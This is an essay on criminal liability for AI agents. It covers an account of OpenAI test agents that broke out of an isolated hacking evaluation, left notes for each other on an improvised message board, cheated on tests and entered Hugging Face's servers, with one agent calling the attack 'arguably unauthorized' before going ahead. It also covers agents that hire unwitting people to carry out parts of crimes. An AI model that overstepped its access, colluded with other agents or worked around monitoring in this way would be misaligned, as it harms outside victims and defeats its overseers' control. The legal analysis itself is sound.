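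Wu proposes asking whose purposes the agent was serving, a test borrowed from the law on human agents. The company would share the customer's permission unless it used the session for its own ends, for instance by using her login to collect wholesale prices for a product of its own. This is a sensible rule for companies that abuse their customers' accounts, but it helps less with the password, where the agent was serving the customer and went too far. Under Wu's rule the company's entry would be authorised only as far as the customer's own would have been, and she had no right to see the list. The rule does not cover the case where neither she nor the company wanted the list opened.

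Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at what each supplier does to help, and to treat the supplier as the one acting once its help passes a limit that is not yet clear. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce concert tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG also passed some requests through its own internet addresses to make them harder to block.

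Many agents already run outside the customer's computer. Wu notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. If such an agent used the salesman's password, the supplier's machine would contact the wholesaler directly, and the Ninth Circuit's first reason for excusing Perplexity would no longer apply. Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor therefore advise companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. Following this advice makes a court more likely to treat the customer as the one who entered, although the café owner types the same request and knows no more about the password either way.

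## The Hugging Face break-in and the US hacking statute

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for help with the test. Nobody had asked the agents to access Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's customers had asked its Assistant to shop on Amazon, so the break-in was an unspecified act on a large scale. The CFAA, the hacking statute at issue in the Amazon case, fits the break-in poorly because its main offences require a person to have accessed a computer intentionally.

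### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software supplied for the purpose and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately, on isolated computers with no internet access. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products because it wanted to find out what its models could do. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

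No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Stuck agents began leaving notes for one another on an improvised message board, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there were among those 198. Most of these agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating. But some had read about the public version of the test and concluded that they also needed to show the right method, so they kept looking. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

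The agents regained internet access on 8 July, after OpenAI had closed off an earlier route, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They then reached dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They performed more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* puts the number of agents at about 1,000, though other reports put it at 1,200.

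On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". The company did not know whose system it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and two days later OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour.

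Some agents mentioned the legal problem in their written reasoning. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but would still serve the goal. Another paused because the task did not cover outside companies, but carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its tests after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some of them connected. Meta blamed a configuration error for a similar break-in, and Google also disclosed one, according to AP's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). In late September OpenAI said its models had also accessed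 Australian government systems. According to a report published beside Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026), OpenAI's agents had reached data held by the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### What the CFAA requires someone to have intended

The CFAA's basic offence requires a person to access the computer "intentionally". The original 1984 wording was "knowingly", but Congress changed it in 1986 so that the offence would cover people who set out to get in, and not those who got in through a mistake or carelessness.

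*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department policy, which requires prosecutors to have evidence that the accused knew, when acting, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Evidence that the accused learned about a break-in a week later is not enough.

Cohen and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, think a prosecutor could use a different part of the statute, section 1030(a)(5)(B). It applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to give a highly capable model the job of exploiting software when its safeguards are deliberately turned off and it has a restricted route to the internet.

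That may well be reckless, but in this provision recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must be intentional. Suppose a man breaks into a clinic's computer to read his former wife's medical file and recklessly deletes the appointment list. He fits the provision because he meant to get in. A company whose agents get into a clinic's computer during a test does not fit it, however reckless the test was, unless somebody meant them to get in. Damage could also be hard to prove, since the CFAA defines it as impairing data or systems, and copying a file may leave both intact. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

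The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limit, because neither covers a defendant who did not mean to enter the computer at all. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that he had written to guess passwords. It spread across the early internet and crashed computers at universities and military sites. He said he had not wanted to cause damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because it was enough that he had intended the unauthorised access. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case, a car maker sent customers' cars a software update that allegedly harmed them, and the court allowed the claim to go ahead. Porsche had intended to send the update, though not to cause harm.

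### The engineers, the managers and the company

An engineer who started the ExploitGym runs did a voluntary act, and the break-in would not have happened without it. OpenAI would also find it harder than Perplexity to argue that somebody else had accessed the computers, because no customer's browser made the connection. That difference may change the result, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

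The engineer's defence is that the agents were meant to break only into software that OpenAI had supplied for the purpose. If a burglar means to rob one house and enters the neighbour's by mistake, the law can treat the intention as covering the neighbour's house, because it was criminal to begin with. The engineer can argue that intending an attack on software supplied for that purpose was not criminal, so there was no criminal intention to transfer to the Hugging Face break-in.

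The charge is a little stronger against anyone who had seen the agents misbehave. OpenAI admits that an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, six weeks before the break-in. Someone on that team could have foreseen that agents would get online again. But going online is not a crime, and the CFAA would require that they intended an agent to enter another company's computers, not just that they expected it to.

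The managers made the decisions that look worst in hindsight. OpenAI's security staff responded to an outage in early July by closing one route and rebuilding the affected system, and the company then resumed the tests. By OpenAI's account, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. The company also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The company can fairly say that it needed to relax some safeguards, because it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do so, but it is much harder to see why the tests had to run without this monitoring.

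This might persuade a jury that the managers were negligent, and perhaps that one of them was reckless, but neither is enough for the CFAA. Wilful blindness would be difficult to prove because clearing the message board was a side effect of the repair, not a way of avoiding the truth. Even if prosecutors proved it, they would have shown only knowledge, and the statute requires intention.

Small changes to the facts would make a manager guilty. Suppose she had read a log on 11 July showing that agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, and had told her team to leave them running overnight to see how far they could get. She would then have wanted the access to continue, knowing that Hugging Face had not agreed to it. If she had read the log and gone home, the case against her would be weaker, like the case against the roofer who read the complaints and did nothing.

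A company is usually convicted through a guilty employee, so if no engineer or manager is guilty, that route to convicting OpenAI fails too. Federal courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew. In a 1987 case about a bank that had not reported large cash withdrawals, an appeals court let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them. That might help prosecutors if one team knew that agents were getting online and another team was about to restart them. But courts have been reluctant to build an intention out of several people's innocent states of mind, and combining what employees knew would not show that any of them wanted the agents inside Hugging Face.

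Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told AP that the situation resembled that of a tiger owner who has not locked the cage. The owner did not want anyone to get hurt but is responsible for leaving it unlocked. The comparison describes the moral case against an AI company well. It works legally for the tiger because homicide law has lesser offences for people who kill through recklessness or gross carelessness, but US hacking law has no equivalent of manslaughter. If an agent broke into a hospital and a patient died because the equipment stopped working, prosecutors could consider a manslaughter charge against the managers. If the same agent, released just as carelessly, only copied the hospital's files, prosecutors would have to rely on the CFAA, which requires intention.

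### Replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee"

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the mismatch to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He said that if you took any of the long reports about the incident and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson).

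Imagining a human employee in the agents' place adds a human mind where there was none, as Florida's attorney general does when imagining ChatGPT as a person. The comparison is persuasive because of the agents' notes. An employee who wrote that an attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then went ahead would have given a prosecutor nearly all the evidence of intention needed. If the employee had done it to pass a test set by the company, the company might well be guilty too. But an agent's note cannot prove what an engineer knew unless the engineer read it in time.

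According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Ohm told the senators that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit it. Read that way, the exercise shows a gap in the law, because a company that uses software instead of staff can bring about the same intrusion, for the same purpose, without anyone at the company committing the crime. Ohm's remedies are mostly civil. LaCasse reports that he proposed letting people sue developers and deployers of AI agents over cyberattacks, and making both liable without proof of fault if an attack causes serious injury or death.

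Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute. His view deserves weight because he helped write the department's policy on when not to prosecute security researchers, so he knows how prosecutors read the intent requirement. He also doubts that an amendment aimed at AI would help, since such laws are supposed to apply whatever the technology. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) agrees that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, but thinks Congress may need to act.

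### After the first break-in

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that the company behind the first incident could say it did not know its agents could do such a thing, but that after several incidents, a company that lets it happen again does so at least knowingly.

The argument is right about foresight, because after July 2026 no large AI developer could credibly say that nobody had thought an agent under test might attack an outside company. OpenAI's claim to be surprised may be weaker than it looks. A US senator's letter to the company (Capitol Releases, 2026) cites a *Time* report in which an OpenAI staffer said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The staffer could have meant agents cheating on tests, which is common, or agents entering other people's computers, which would be much more damaging to OpenAI.

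Foreseeing that something may happen is still different from knowing that it will. Suppose a laboratory has found that an agent breaks into a stranger's computer in one of every 1,000 test runs, and it then starts 10,000 runs. It should expect about ten break-ins, and the chance of none is roughly one in 22,000. The laboratory is practically certain that break-ins will happen, although it cannot say which runs will cause them or who the victims will be.

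Criminal courts have been wary of treating certainty of this kind as knowledge. A firm that digs a long railway tunnel can be almost sure that some worker will be badly hurt, yet nobody treats its directors as having knowingly injured him. One reason is that tunnels are useful and the firm takes precautions. A laboratory that could have removed most of the risk by switching on a monitor, but chose not to, would have a weaker claim to the same leniency. OpenAI found that using the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT product could reduce its models' tendency to attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

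Even if a court accepted that such a laboratory acted knowingly, the 1986 amendment would be an obstacle to conviction. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the basic offence, and someone who is resigned to break-ins does not have them as an objective. A European court applying conditional intent to a similar offence could convict because the managers had foreseen the break-ins and accepted them. Kajunju's argument therefore suits a country with that rule, or an American offence that requires only recklessness, better than it suits the CFAA.

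### Whom federal officials say they would pursue

Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that the bureau should concentrate on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He said it could not punish someone who lawfully made a model that a criminal then altered. He was answering Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who has opened his own investigation of the incidents. Patel's approach would exclude every break-in that an AI company has disclosed, because none of the companies built its models to commit crimes. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said that "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that", without committing the Justice Department to anything specific.

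Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The CFAA doesn't require malice, and federal prosecutors can bring a case without the victim's support, but a jury would probably hear about the remark. AP found that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation by late September. Federal prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over the break-ins as of early December.

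The only court case about Hugging Face that bears on the criminal question is civil. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September under the state's computer-access law, which also defines crimes. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The law's main offences require a person to act knowingly and cover causing a computer to be accessed. A ruling on what "knowingly" means for a company whose agents have gone astray would therefore matter to the state's prosecutors.

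Some commentators hoped that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, five weeks before the break-in, would make prosecutions easier. Trade publications have described the order as treating AI agents as tools. The part on crime doesn't use the word "tool", but the description is fair because it refers to people using AI for a purpose. Section 4, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It also mentions "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully, where somebody then puts the data to a criminal or unlawful use.

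A president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first but can't change the elements of an offence, and section 5 of the order requires officials to carry it out consistently with existing law. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they write that the order, together with the summer's incidents, exposes companies to liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The order would put the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign near the top of prosecutors' list, since they used Claude to break in. It doesn't help with a company that used its agents for a lawful test and lost control of them. The order covers criminals who use AI, and Patel refers to criminals who build it, but neither mentions people who are careless with it.

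### Australia's rule on corporate culture

Australian federal law can find a company at fault without a guilty manager. Where an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, Part 2.5 of the Criminal Code says a court must attribute that state of mind to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly "authorised or permitted the commission of the offence". Prosecutors can prove authorisation or permission through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also show that the company's culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the provision, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance with it. Corporate culture means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either across the company or in the part of it where the events took place.

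The wording of the Code's hacking offences also suits cases involving AI agents. A person commits a crime if they intentionally cause access to restricted data, meaning data behind an access control such as a password, and know that the access is unauthorised. A person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. Starting an agent that later breaks in could meet that test, so a prosecutor would not have to argue about whose access it was.

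Suppose a laboratory's managers get a weekly table showing how many times its agents have entered outside systems, usually two or three. No manager asks for a break-in, but the staff who finish tests fastest get bonuses, and the only engineer who proposed pausing the runs got a sarcastic reply, after which the runs continued. An American prosecutor would still need to find someone who intended a particular entry. In Australia, a prosecutor could argue that the laboratory tolerated unauthorised access as a practice, and that the law therefore treats the company as having intended it.

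The rule would therefore reach further than the American one, but it has limits. The conduct has to be that of an "employee, agent or officer", and the drafters of the 1990s meant a human or corporate agent, not software. A prosecutor would therefore have to rely on the conduct of the employee who launched the run. The laboratory could also argue that nobody can authorise or permit "the commission of the offence" if no human being committed one. The prosecution would reply that the company itself committed it, through its employee's conduct combined with the fault found in its corporate culture. The wording allows that reading but does not clearly require it, and prosecutors have used the culture provisions so rarely that there is little case law.

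On the known facts, OpenAI would have a reasonable defence in Australia too. It had forbidden internet access, tested the barriers and responded to the outage, which is evidence against a culture of tolerating break-ins. The prosecution's strongest evidence would be the warning in late May that never reached the right people and the decision not to monitor the tests. Those show poor supervision, but not necessarily indifference to crime, and the culture must have led to breaches of the hacking provision in particular.

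Repeated incidents would change this assessment more in Australia than in the United States. Kajunju's point about a fourth break-in fails under American law because foreseeing an event is not the same as intending it. Under the Australian rule, a company's failure to change anything after three break-ins would be good evidence of what it was prepared to tolerate. The access to Australian government systems could give local prosecutors a reason to try the argument, although a foreign company's test failure is unlikely to lead to a criminal trial in Canberra.

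### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In the United States, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, want to amend the CFAA. Graham reported on 1 October that they had introduced legislation to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents. Hawley argued at the hearing that agents are products, and that if a company recklessly makes one that crashes a hospital's emergency department, the people who made it should be responsible.

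The fullest published summary of the bill, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out different tests for operators and developers:

- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer is liable if it fails to put reasonable safeguards in place against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it.

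The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit CFAA offences.

The test for operators is confusing, because an agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense. If the operator must know that its agent is going to cause damage, the provision hardly improves on the existing law. Roll Call describes it as liability for reckless deployment, which would be a real change. Suppose the café owner learns from a report that her price-comparison agent used a salesman's password to open a wholesaler's discount list. The next month she asks for another comparison and says nothing about passwords, hoping the agent will not do it again. If it does, the second entry is hard to call intentional under the present CFAA, because she did not ask for the list, but she knowingly took the risk. A rule about reckless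 deployment would cover her, provided the entry caused damage or loss.

The test for developers is a much larger change, since "should have known" is a negligence standard. It also requires only that the developer should have known the agent was able to hack, not that it was likely to. Any leading model can now find and exploit security flaws, so nearly every major developer would meet that part of the test, and its guilt would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

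A court applying the test to facts like OpenAI's would have no difficulty with capability, because the company was measuring how well its models could hack. On safeguards, the defence would point to the isolated computers and the previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, while the prosecution would point to the monitoring software that OpenAI had but was not using. A conviction seems possible. Like Florida's proposed offence, the bill could not apply retroactively to the events that prompted it.

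The summaries do not give maximum sentences, so the best guide is the existing penalties in the CFAA, which the bill would amend. Obtaining information without authorisation carries up to one year in prison for a first offence, or five if, for example, the offender did it for financial gain. Recklessly causing damage after an intentional break-in carries up to five years if the harm is serious enough, and causing damage intentionally up to ten. Murphy has said that executives could go to jail. Jailing them under a negligence test would be harsh by the standards of most serious crimes. Italy's new offence for missing safety measures, by comparison, punishes negligence only if it is gross.

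The bill's requirement of reasonable safeguards raises a problem for developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run the model on their own machine and strip out its safeguards. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban such models. If safeguards count as reasonable only when users can't remove them, the bill might amount to a ban. Otherwise, a careless operator could be the only person left to prosecute. Patel's remark about models that criminals alter suggests that the FBI would prefer the narrower reading.

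A criminal penalty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own records, and two of the victims would otherwise not have known. Ohm told the senators that no law requires AI companies to report that somebody has hacked or misused their most advanced models. If a search could produce evidence for a prosecution, some company lawyers will advise against it. Written records create a similar problem. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because a careful analysis can rebut a charge of recklessness. But the same record would be strong evidence for the prosecution if it showed that a manager had overruled someone who predicted the break-in. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring companies to report incidents and treating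 prompt reports leniently.

Most of the resistance in the Senate has been about competition with China, which Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed at the hearing. Competition is a stronger argument against a general slowdown than against punishing companies for breaking into other people's computers. The White House prefers voluntary measures. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed a commitment to safety controls that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he saw a growing understanding that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

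Hawley and Murphy's bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Both senators have terms that run until 2031, so they can reintroduce it, but it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Hawley disagrees with much of his own party on the subject. A duty to report incidents looks easier to pass than a new crime, because it would require less of companies and even some of the senators who worry about China showed interest in it. Ashley Moody, another Republican, questioned the witnesses about such a duty.

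## AI agents that hire people who do not know the plan

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did everything through computers, but an agent with a bank card can also pay people to act for it. Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (April 2026) that agents will soon be able to organise crimes by recruiting people and telling each of them only their own part. The recruits may not know that they are taking part in a crime, and no court can convict the agent because it is software. Krook concludes that often nobody would be guilty under English law.

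AI agents can already pay people for physical tasks through websites. On the best known, RentAHuman, an agent can post a task, choose a worker and pay once the worker sends proof of completion. One agent's listing, which Krook reproduces, was for somebody to meet "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

### Many workers, few jobs

RentAHuman opened on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*. In early December it advertised more than 787,000 worker profiles, but its home page did not show the number of completed jobs.

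Outside counts suggest that AI agents hire few people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 listings on 20 February, of which 99 had come through channels meant for software. Only 37 were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker hired. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, 72 carried a label linking the requester to an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only 20 display names, and nobody had verified the labels. Two rival sites were nearly empty, and still were in August.

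A WIRED reporter who offered himself on RentAHuman for two days earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Agents have had more success with ordinary jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent run by Andon Labs hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco, with the company as their legal employer. Agents can recruit people, but they don't yet do so on a scale that would support widespread crime, and Krook's hiring scenarios are hypothetical.

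### A planner that cannot be guilty

In the usual innocent-agent case, a guilty person directs someone who does not know the plan. The worker Krook describes is also unaware of it, but takes instructions from an AI system, which cannot be guilty either.

Suppose an AI agent hires a courier to collect a bronze statue from a front garden and tells him that the owner has sold it. He drives it to a storage unit. He isn't guilty of theft, because theft in England requires dishonesty and he honestly believed the owner had agreed. The AI agent's records may show that the owner never sold the statue, but nobody can prosecute the AI agent. That leaves the person who set it running, and the innocent-agent rule applies to them only if they had the dishonest intention that the courier lacked.

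Dividing a crime into errands can protect many workers from criminal liability at once. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find out everything about somebody's daily routine. The agent pays several strangers to record one ordinary fact each, and only the agent and the user see all the facts together.

Under *Johnson v Youden*, a 1950 English case that Krook relies on, a person can be convicted of helping with a crime only if they knew the "essential matters" that make it one. Each person the AI agent hires knows only a single fact, and a court can't add up what all of them knew and attribute the total to one of them.

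Harassment in England requires a course of conduct, which means at least two occasions if there is one victim. Each stranger went only once, so none of them completed a course of conduct alone. But the harassment statute treats conduct that one person procures from another as the procurer's own. If the victim notices the strangers and is frightened, their separate visits can add up to one course of conduct by the user.

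### How much a worker has to know

A helper can be convicted without knowing every detail of the crime. In a Northern Irish case that reached the House of Lords in 1978, Maxwell had guided a car to a pub, knowing that the men in it planned an attack but not what weapon they would use. They threw a bomb, and the Lords upheld his conviction because bombing was among the crimes he had expected. A general suspicion that something is illegal is not enough to convict an accomplice, but a court can treat someone who deliberately avoided asking as having known.

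Some offences require less knowledge. Someone who passes on stolen money can be guilty of money laundering even if they only suspect that it was stolen. A courier carrying drugs in a sealed parcel has a defence only if he had no reason to suspect what was in it. Splitting up a plan therefore protects the man with the statue better than it protects someone who agrees to receive large payments for a stranger.

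Some of the listings that worried Mehta and Deshkumar also contained too much information for workers to claim innocence. One offered $60 an hour to discreetly represent another person's professional profile in job interviews and daily team calls. Anyone who took that job would know they were deceiving an employer. Another offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, which ought to make most people suspicious.

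Software can also encourage a person who understands the crime. Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot told him he could do it. The judge accepted that the chatbot had influenced him but noted that his intention came first, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*. Chail pleaded guilty and received a nine-year sentence, so he was held criminally responsible despite the chatbot's part in the crime.

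### A lawful goal that ends in a pyramid scheme

In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that it has organised a pyramid scheme. People the agent hired registered a company, arranged its finances and held weekly meetings. The user never wanted a crime. Krook thinks neither the user nor the developer would be liable, and the workers' liability would depend on what they knew.

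A smaller version has already happened. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports that an agent in Australia exploited a security flaw to jump the queue for a full class. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) ran simulated businesses whose agents had to make money. They found that agents under pressure to recover losses often made harmful choices, including dark-web activity. A user who can see that the business is losing money therefore has more reason to expect harmful choices than one whose agent is doing well.

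The pyramid scheme is a poor example of unwitting work, though. Someone who tells recruits that they will earn mainly by recruiting others knows what makes the scheme a pyramid, and not knowing that pyramid schemes are illegal is no defence. The person who booked the room for the presentation, however, may know nothing about the scheme.

Krook also clears the user too quickly. English consumer law makes it an offence for a trader to run a pyramid scheme, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the trader knew what it was. Traders have a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. If a court treated the user as a trader and the agent's acts as the user's, this defence would probably fail, because the user typed one line and left for several weeks.

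If the agent had raised the money by lying to a bank, the user would not be guilty of fraud, because fraud requires dishonesty. Whether there is a liability gap can therefore depend on which crime the agent chooses. A gap can also protect people who profit later, because money laundering requires money that came from an offence. If nobody committed the fraud, a user who knowingly keeps the proceeds may not be guilty of laundering. Prosecutors would have to try another charge, such as theft by keeping money that the bank paid by mistake.

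### A user nobody can identify

In another scenario, the user hides behind a shell company or runs a freely available model that needs no account. The agent hires workers who carry out the crime, and investigators don't know what the user asked for. If the agent hired the courier who took the statue, the police might find him within a day but never learn whether the user had ordered a theft or had only asked for garden ornaments.

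Krook lists this user as not liable. An English court could convict the user if the police found them and prosecutors proved that they ordered the theft, so the obstacle is evidence. But Krook is right to worry about the courier, because the police may be tempted to blame the only human they can find. The agent's messages to the courier would be his best defence. They would be weaker evidence about the user, since an agent can misreport the user's instructions.

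Paying a worker may also reveal who the user is. Built In says that RentAHuman pays workers in cryptocurrency, but JURIST's commentator, who checked the payment page, found ordinary card payments and bank transfers. Those records would give investigators a name or at least an account.

A helper who knows the plan is easier to convict than the user. Suppose a neighbour realises that the statue is being stolen and holds the gate open for the unsuspecting courier. A person can normally be convicted as an accomplice only if somebody else committed the crime, and the prosecution may be unable to prove that anyone did. However, the Serious Crime Act 2007 punishes intentionally assisting an offence whether or not anybody commits it. Krook overlooks this Act when suggesting that people who help plan a bank robbery generally escape liability if the user abandons it.

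### A user with a team of agents

Krook's last scenario resembles a criminal gang. A user instructs several agents, which set up more agents, and these hire people. Workers in one branch know nothing about the other branches, and the user may never learn who the workers are.

If the user ordered the theft of the statue, the extra layers between the user and the courier shouldn't matter. They consist only of software and a deceived man, and neither makes the kind of free and informed choice that broke the chain of causation when Marco Bosque injected himself with heroin.

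The result changes if a worker commits a worse crime than the user ordered. Suppose another worker knows about the theft and injures the owner when she comes out to stop him. Krook says a user is responsible for a further crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. English law is narrower, because the UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule for accomplices in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence that the user intended to help with the further crime.

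Krook does not mention another gap, which concerns conspiracy. Four people who agree to steal a statue are guilty of conspiracy as soon as they agree, whereas one person who makes the same plan with four AI agents is not, because a conspiracy needs at least two people. Unless a special offence applies, as it does to preparing terrorism, the police have to wait until the user's conduct goes beyond preparation and becomes an attempt.

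If the user asked the team only for something lawful, the difficulty is the same as with the pyramid scheme, and the chain of agents makes it harder to show that the user foresaw the crime.

### How large the gap is

Krook measures the gap by counting how often the user, agent, developer and worker would each be liable across five scenarios. These include a user who deliberately prompts a crime and a group of users who act together. Of the 20 combinations of party and scenario, the party is clearly liable in one, might be liable in ten and is not liable in nine.

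The count of nine parties who escape liability exaggerates the problem. Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which is never liable, even in the scenario where its user is plainly guilty. Another is the user nobody can identify. The other three are the user and the developer of the agent that was given a lawful goal, and the developer in the scenario with a team of agents. A developer's innocence leaves no gap in liability if the user ordered the crime. The remaining gap is the case where no human intended the crime but the offence requires intention.

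Negligence law fills part of this gap. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to cut heating costs, and it hires a handyman to seal a draughty vent beside a gas boiler. If fumes kill a tenant, the handyman could be charged with gross negligence manslaughter, because anyone who works near boilers should know what the vent is for. The landlord also owed the tenant a duty of care, but to convict the landlord, a jury would have to find that letting the agent order work on a gas system unchecked was an extremely serious lapse. No similar offence covers carelessly causing the theft of a statue.

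Platforms could catch some crimes before they happen. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans illegal tasks and makes users responsible for their automation tools, but it is a contract term and creates no criminal duty. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which looked for signs such as requests to create accounts or to pay outside the platform. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and only one of those was harmless. The researchers wrote the rules after studying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. They would also miss the courier's job, because a request to collect a statue looks ordinary.

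Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 probably applies to such a marketplace if it has enough British users. Under the Act, sites must deal with illegal content and should judge an automated post by the state of mind of the person assumed to control the software. That gives them the human state of mind that Krook finds missing, but they still need grounds to infer a crime, and the courier's listing contains none. Sites would do more good by verifying who is paying, which would help the police find the anonymous user.

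### Krook's remedies

Krook proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. This would give prosecutors an extra charge against users who deliberately seek a crime, but it would not cover the pyramid scheme, because its user did not bypass any safeguards. Krook concedes that the offence might also catch researchers who test safeguards for good reasons.

Drawing on Australian cases, Krook would look for a guilty state of mind in a developer's systems and policies. Krook would also impose strict liability for harm to society as a whole, as with chemical pollution. A chemical company can usually find out why a tank leaked and repair it, but Krook admits that developers still can't prevent every bypass after twenty years of research. Strict liability could therefore punish a developer that had done everything possible.

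Users would face strict liability for risks that are common knowledge. Krook compares them to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who is liable under the Animals Act 1971 even without being careless. That Act deals with compensation, and strict liability may not be fair when it leads to a criminal record. Krook also accepts that, for an agent that had never misbehaved before, the test would depend on what the user could have known, which was the original difficulty.

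Krook would also hold workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, and expects courts to develop a duty to take care when dealing with agents. Strict liability is the hardest of these proposals to defend. The courier could have asked for a receipt, but an agent could have sent him a false one, and convicting him would punish the person with the least information. A duty of care is more reasonable, but workers can take extra care only if they know they are dealing with an agent. In February, RentAHuman's own data recorded a human requester for 300 of the site's 303 listings, including all 99 that came through channels meant for software.

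## Proposals for attributing what an agent does

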